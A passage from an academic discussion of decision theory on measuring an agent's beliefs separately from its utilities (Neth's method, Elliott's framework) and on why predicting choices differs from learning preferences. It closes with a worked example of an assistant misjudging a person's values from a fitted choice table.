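But historians can't question the dead, and an observer who has only a company's past decisions may not be able to recreate the circumstances in which they were made. Asking questions also becomes impractical when there are very many states, as with the hidden-string agent. Even a complete set of answers would not separate values from planning errors, because answers are more behaviour, and Mindermann and Armstrong's observer can't separate the two despite knowing how the person would behave in every situation.

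### Measuring beliefs separately

If the observer could measure the agent's beliefs separately, finding the utilities would be a linear problem. Linear programming can determine whether any utilities fit, so the observer would also learn whether a failed search was due to inconsistent choices. If the measurement is not exact, the observer has to allow a small error in each comparison.

Neth shows that such a measurement can work even for agents whose preferences have no representation. The method uses only bets with the same two prizes. It assumes that the agent, Ann, can rank all such bets, that her ranking is transitive, and that it stays the same if the prizes change. She must prefer some prize to another, and must never like a bet more than its better prize or less than its worse one. Adding the same extra way of winning to two bets must not change her preference between them. Events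 must also divide as finely as Savage required.

Under these conditions, exactly one probability function matches Ann's ranking of events by likelihood. The observer can measure it by comparing events with calibrating states, as in Savage's procedure.

The conditions place no restrictions on choices among acts with three or more outcomes. An observer can therefore measure Ann's probabilities even if she prefers lottery B to lottery A, gives the common answers to Allais's problems, or cannot compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star. This also makes decision theory more useful as advice. If observers could measure probabilities only for people who already maximise expected utility, they could measure them only for people who don't need the advice. With Neth's method, an adviser can measure Ann's probabilities and then show her that A is better.

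The method has limits. Someone who enjoys the thrill of gambling may prefer a bet to getting its better prize for certain. Other people's degrees of belief may not add up as probabilities do. Neth also discusses a monk who may have beliefs about the weather but is indifferent between all outcomes, so no bet could reveal those beliefs. The method also requires the observer to be able to offer new bets, so it does not help with a fixed list that contains too few.

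With a fixed list, it would help to have evidence of the agent's confidence that does not come from its choices. Elliott's framework allows for such evidence because it separates the ranking of events by confidence from the ranking of acts by preference. Suppose an observer has a list built from a 3SAT formula and also knows, perhaps from the agent's own report, whether the agent is more confident in *e*ᵢ than in *t*₁ for each variable. The observer could then immediately work out each variable's setting.

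A realist can treat such a report as evidence about a belief that also influences choices. Meacham and Weisberg's view supports this, since they think beliefs are connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as preference. For a strict constructivist, a report matters only if it helps predict how the agent would bet. Either way, the observer needs some reason to trust the report.

### When prediction is enough

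An observer who only wants to predict an agent's next choice can use a state-dependent table, which is easy to fit and predicts well as long as new choices come from the same source as the old ones. This may be enough for a shop deciding how many umbrellas to stock.

The observer can even use the table after the agent learns some kinds of new information. If a horse drops out of a race, the observer can delete its row and use the rest of the table to predict the agent's new choices, because under P2 an agent choosing between two acts ignores states in which they give the same outcome.

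Predicting what someone will do is different from knowing what they want. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking perfectly without inferring that the person wants to quit. Mindermann and Armstrong note that researchers often prefer learning a reward function to copying behaviour when the system has to do better than the person, work in new environments, or be interpretable.

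An assistant that knows more than the person it helps is in the first of these situations. In the earlier example, Ben gives horse A a 30% chance of winning and values a motorcycle at 40% of a car. Suppose the assistant knows that A's chance is really 35%, and can get Ben either a motorcycle for certain or a bet that pays a car if A wins. By Ben's own values, the motorcycle is better, because it is worth 40% of a car and the bet, at A's real chance, is worth 35%.

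Now suppose the assistant has fitted the average of Ann's and Ben's tables, which correctly predicts Ben's choices among all nine acts. In this table, the motorcycle is worth 32.5% of a car if A wins and about 23% if B wins. With the correct chances of 35% for A and 65% for B, the motorcycle is worth 0.35 × 0.325 + 0.65 × 0.231, or about 0.26 of a car, so the assistant would choose the bet.

Requiring a single belief and a single utility function would not by itself prevent this mistake. A 26% chance for A and a utility of 0.3 for the motorcycle also reproduce Ben's ranking of the nine acts, and with that utility the assistant would still favour the bet after substituting the correct chances. To choose well for Ben, the assistant would also need comparisons that narrow down the motorcycle's utility, such as a choice between the motorcycle and a 35% chance of the car in a draw whose odds Ben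 knows.
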